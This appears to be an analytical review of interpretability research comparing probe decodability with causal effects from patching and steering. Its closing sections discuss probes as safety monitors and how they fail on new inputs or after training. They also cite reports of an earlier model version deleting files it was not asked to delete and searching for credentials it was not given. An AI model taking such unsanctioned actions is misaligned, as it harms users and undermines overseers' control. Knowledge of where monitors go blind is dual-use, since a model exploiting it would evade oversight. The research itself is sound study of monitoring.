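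Comparing a trained network with an untrained copy helps to separate what the network has learned from what the map can fit by itself, much as random labels do for a probe. Sutter and colleagues followed a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that began to learn the indirect-object task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly perfectly accurate at every stage, even before training, so its accuracy was not evidence that the model had learned the task. One- and two-layer maps reached perfect accuracy only later in training, and a linear map came close only in the fully trained model.

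## How far do decodability and use come apart in tested networks?

In 2025 and 2026, several researchers both probed and edited the same network, so the probing and editing results can be compared directly. When an edit along a decodable direction changes nothing, that is little evidence that the network doesn't use the direction, unless the same kind of edit has an effect elsewhere in that network. Not every study could show such an effect.

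### Counting shapes in an image

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of mismatch in a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Their network counts black shapes, from one to ten, and made no errors on its test images. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the patches and provides the classifier's input.

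They compared an image of two shapes with a copy that lacked one of them, so the network answered 2 for the first image and 1 for the second. They then patched activations between the images in both directions, one token at a single layer each time. The object token in the table belongs to the shape that appears in both images, so patching it neither adds nor removes a shape. The probes had to predict the total count from a single token.

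| Token | Layers | Probe accuracy for the count | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Low | Answer changes to the source image's count |
| Object | Last | Above 90% | None |
| CLS | Middle | Above 90% | None |
| CLS | Last | High | Answer changes to the source image's count |

Patching each token changed the answer at some layers, and the pattern held for 20 pairs of images, so a faulty patch doesn't explain the null results. The architecture explains the null result for object tokens, which can affect the answer only if a later attention block moves information from them to CLS. Patching them after the last such block can't have any effect, however accurate the probe. Huang and Chang's preliminary explanation for the middle-layer CLS result is that later layers may still be adding information from the object tokens, which keep the base image's count. If so, later layers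 override the patch, and the result doesn't show that the network never uses the count in CLS at that depth.

The opposite mismatch, where activations affect the answer but a probe can't accurately decode the count from them, may be smaller than it looks. The probe had to choose among ten counts, while the patch only had to change a 1 to a 2, and a rough signal for "more than one" would be enough to do that. In one test with three shapes in the source image and one in the base image, patching the remaining shape's token at layers 7 and 8 raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

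### A direction that matters but decodes poorly

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied language models also trained on images. In each model they computed the difference between the average activations for text and for images, then removed that direction while the model solved text-only problems. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing it from the early layers cut accuracy on questions about coloured objects from 81.3% to 52.7% and did not harm a control task. The effect was larger than that of removing any of 100 random directions, and 38.3 standard deviations above their average.

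At layer 8, the researchers also tested how well single directions distinguish navigation problems from Boolean logic problems. The influential direction scored 54.0%, while random directions averaged 82.5% and a probe on the whole activation scored 100%. A researcher who ranked directions by this accuracy would have discarded the one with the largest effect.

However, the two results concern different tasks. The large effect was on the coloured-objects task, and removing the direction from this model hardly affected navigation. The direction was also built to separate text from images, so there was no particular reason to expect it to separate two kinds of text. Navigation and logic problems use such different words that almost any direction distinguishes them. The comparison shows that accuracy on a convenient contrast is a poor guide to a direction's importance, but not that the model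 solves a task using a direction that lacks the relevant information.

BAGEL, a model that interprets and generates images, provides a better controlled case. It has a separate pathway for each job, and Zhang and colleagues computed a direction for each pathway. The direction for interpreting images distinguished the two tasks with 72.9% accuracy, well above random directions, but removing it did not selectively harm spatial tasks. Removing the other pathway's direction from the same layers lowered accuracy on spatial tasks by 16.8 percentage points more than on control tasks, so this kind of edit can have a selective effect in BAGEL. Removing a 16-dimensional subspace for the interpreting pathway lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and 32.3 points on control tasks. The model evidently uses something in that subspace, but not specifically for spatial reasoning.

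Their third example is weaker. In a model called Emu3, a probe classified with 90.4% accuracy whether a described route ended ahead of or behind its start, although the model answered only 12–18% of the same questions correctly. They conclude that Emu3 has the information but fails to use it. But the probe did best at the embedding layer, where the network has hardly computed anything, so the probe itself may have computed the endpoint from the words of the instructions. The questions also have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and a score far below that suggests that many of the model's replies were in the wrong form.

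### Equal fits, unequal steering

Two probes can fit their labels equally well but give directions with very different effects. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, trained probes for five traits in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that could search the web, run code, edit files or ask the user for help. The probe for risk-taking explained 79.5% of the variation in its labels ($R^2$ = 0.795), and the probe for eagerness to use tools explained 79.2%. Both probes came from the same layer, and their directions were nearly perpendicular.

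Adding the tool-use direction at the highest strength tested raised the average number of tool calls, not counting requests for help, from 0.30 to 4.00 per scenario. The number of calls varied so much between scenarios that this increase was only 0.39 standard deviations. Adding the risk direction produced no reliable increase, and Yap calls it "causally inert".

That description is too strong, because adding the risk direction at a lower strength made the model much less likely to ask the user for help (a change of 1.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.68 for the tool-use direction). The model mostly stopped acting, making no tool calls in 70% of scenarios, up from 38%. So the edit changed the model's behaviour a great deal without making it take more risks. The successful edit is also hard to interpret, because it was 12.8 times the typical (root-mean-square) size of the residual stream.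 It is evidence that the model can be edited far outside its normal range, but not that the model relies on the direction.

The same study shows that the timing of an edit can produce a null result. Steering for autonomy at every token of the prompt and the response raised tool use by 1.01 standard deviations. The same edit had almost no effect (0.02) when Yap applied it only while the model was writing its response.

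### A null result with a weak check

People tend to take more risks after a loss that exists only on paper and fewer after a loss they have settled, which economists call the realization effect. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for the distinction between paper and realized losses in Gemma 3 4B. They used 756 pairs of prompts to compute the mean difference between the model's activations on "paper" and "realized" prompts. In new pairs, the "realized" prompt lay further along this direction 91.1% of the time, or 80.6% when the prompts asked the model to choose a wager.

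They then steered along the direction at five strengths, one of them negative. The median change in the wager was zero at every strength. The mean wager, on a scale that went up to 1,000 Swiss francs, rose by 7 to 15 francs, even at the negative strength.

To check that the edit had an effect, they asked the model to label each situation as "realized" or "paper". Steering one way raised the share of "realized" answers from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12.0%. This is a weak effect on the judgement that the direction should influence most. The check also used a slightly different version of the direction, and some of its prompts contained the instructions twice. An edit that hardly changes how the model classifies a situation can't be a strong test of whether its wagers depend on that classification.

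A comparison without steering supports the negative conclusion. Pairs of matched prompts that differed more along the direction did not differ more in the wager (correlation 0.07). Across the 25 models that Walsh and Barkett tested with prompts alone, settled losses raised wagers, whereas studies of people have found that settled losses lower them. Gemma may therefore have had no realization effect for the direction to explain.

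Whole-state patching can show that a site matters even when steering there has little effect. Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, studied a transformer with 25.7 million parameters that answers questions about cause and effect in artificial data. When a hidden common cause makes a correlation misleading, the model follows the correlation, although a probe can decode the causal structure. Patching the tokens that describe the evidence with activations from a run where that evidence was blanked out produced 89% of the change caused by blanking it out in the input. Steering at the same site, by adding the average difference in activations between the two runs, reduced the model's bias towards the correlation only from 0.38 to 0.26, far from the target of 0.08.

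### Answers decoded during written reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and a probe may be able to decode the final answer partway through. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) proposes that the probe may then be detecting the name the model is about to write, rather than a decision the model has already made.

They used artificial puzzles with several candidate answers and chose the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, if it had not yet mentioned the right one. At that token they trained one probe to predict the next candidate mentioned and another to predict the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe scored 96.6% (chance was 23.4%) and the second scored 22.1% (chance was 18.6%). The final answer became easy to decode only when the model was about to write it in its conclusion. Accuracy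 was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer appeared there, 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before.

This pattern reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice exam questions. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 62.8 points, while the probe for the next mention beat its baseline by only 23.0. The model, task, type of probe and token positions all differed from the first experiment, so the reason for the reversal is unclear. Their attempt to separate these factors failed because some of the probes did not train properly.

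Han and colleagues also tried to test causal use by steering along the gradient of the probe's output. As a check, they steered at the point where the model writes its final answer, where a working edit should change that answer, but none of the 400 answers changed. They therefore declare the whole steering experiment uninterpretable, and its null results can't show whether the model uses the decoded information.

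A later exploratory test replaced the whole activation before one candidate's name with the activation from before another's. The model then wrote the second name 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed only 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.3% without an edit. The change in names is nearly inevitable, because the activation just before a name has to contain what the model needs to write that name. The stability of the final answer doesn't show that the model had already decided, because it could still work out the answer from the puzzle and the rest of its reasoning, which the edit left in place.

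### Where decoding and control agree

The language of a text is easy to decode, and models also seem to use the direction that separates languages. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) chose the principal component, out of 150 at each layer, that best separated sentences in two languages, without training a probe. In Qwen 3.5-2B, adding five times the average difference between English and Chinese at layer 18 made the output 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for random edits of the same size. The method also worked between English and Spanish, which share an alphabet, and in a small Llama model. In one Llama example, steering changed the response from Spanish to English, but the model still refused the request.

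Five times the average difference is a large edit, but at the last layer half the average difference was enough to produce 98.1% Chinese. When the model was answering Chinese prompts, removing the direction at early or middle layers had no effect and left the output 89.0% Chinese, while removing it at the last layer reduced this to 17.6%. So at layer 18 the direction can control the language, but the model doesn't need it there, presumably because later layers can recover the language from other information.

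Such agreement is less surprising for language than for many other concepts, because almost every word a model writes must depend on which language it is writing in.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a more complex case in which decodability and use agreed. The researchers studied destructive actions by an earlier version of the model, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. In ordinary transcripts, directions for positive emotions such as "peaceful" were more active just before these actions, and those for negative emotions were less active. Steering towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common. Steering towards negative emotions made them rarer, apparently because the model deliberated more before acting.

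Causal tests are modestly better than probes for choosing where to steer a model. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, ranked attention heads for making a model refuse, making it less sycophantic, and making it write in verse. For verse, they ran the model on a request for prose and replaced one head's activations at a time with those from a request for verse. They then ranked heads by their pure indirect effect, which is how much more likely the replacement made the verse reply relative to the prose one.

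They steered the chosen heads in three models and counted a success only if a judge gave the reply full marks for the concept, fluency and relevance. Success averaged 40% for heads chosen by patching, 34% for heads chosen by probe accuracy and 27% for random heads. Probe-chosen heads did best outright in 5 of the 27 combinations of model, task and steering method. Heads chosen by setting them to zero, which is also a causal test, averaged only 26%, so choosing heads with a crude edit to the network is not enough to beat a probe. The comparison used the same 50 pairs of prompts to choose the heads and to test them, so it does not show how large patching's advantage would be on new prompts.

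### Probes used only as monitors

A probe can be a useful alarm even if the model doesn't use the information it detects. A probe on the counting network's last-layer object tokens would predict the count accurately even though those tokens no longer affect the answer. The probe's output and the network's answer agree because both depend on the image. New inputs or further training could break this kind of agreement without the probe detecting it.

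In Xun's small model, a detector meant to recognise problems with a misleading correlation and trigger a correction failed on new inputs. It fired on about 7% of ordinary responses and on none of the 2,400 responses that needed correcting, so the system behaved exactly as if it had no correction. The threshold may partly explain this, since Xun describes the detector as calibrated to fire on none of the unfamiliar problems in its calibration set. But a related result doesn't depend on a threshold. A probe that separated types of problem with an AUROC of 0.962 scored as low as 0.366, which is worse than chance, on a type left out of its training. On an outside benchmark it scored between 0.022 and 0.292, so its ranking was largely reversed.

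This result comes from one detector in a tiny model with artificial data, and the failure of Google's short-prompt probes on long prompts is more relevant to deployed systems. But Xun's result shows that a monitor can stop firing on exactly the inputs it was built to detect, rather than losing accuracy gradually.

Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into an assistant. According to the system card, a feature's effect on the model's behaviour often changed during this stage, and there was no clear relation between a feature's causal effect and how much its typical activation had changed. A developer therefore can't assume that a feature has the same effect after training just because its activations look similar.

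The card also describes a feature for unsafe and risky code that would be hard to use for monitoring, even in one version of the model. In one transcript, the model searched for login credentials it had not been given. Weakening the feature made the model pursue its task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the search, but by making the model recognise the danger and refuse. If the feature works this way in unedited runs, a high reading could come before either a risky action or a refusal, so an alarm based on it would sometimes be false.

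A monitor would be more reliable if the model could not produce the behaviour without the feature that the monitor detects. This is hard to establish because, as the erasure experiments show, models often keep other copies of the same information. Even a successful causal test applies only to the version of the model tested, so after each round of training the developer has to score the monitor again on fresh examples of the behaviour, including kinds of input that the probe has not seen.
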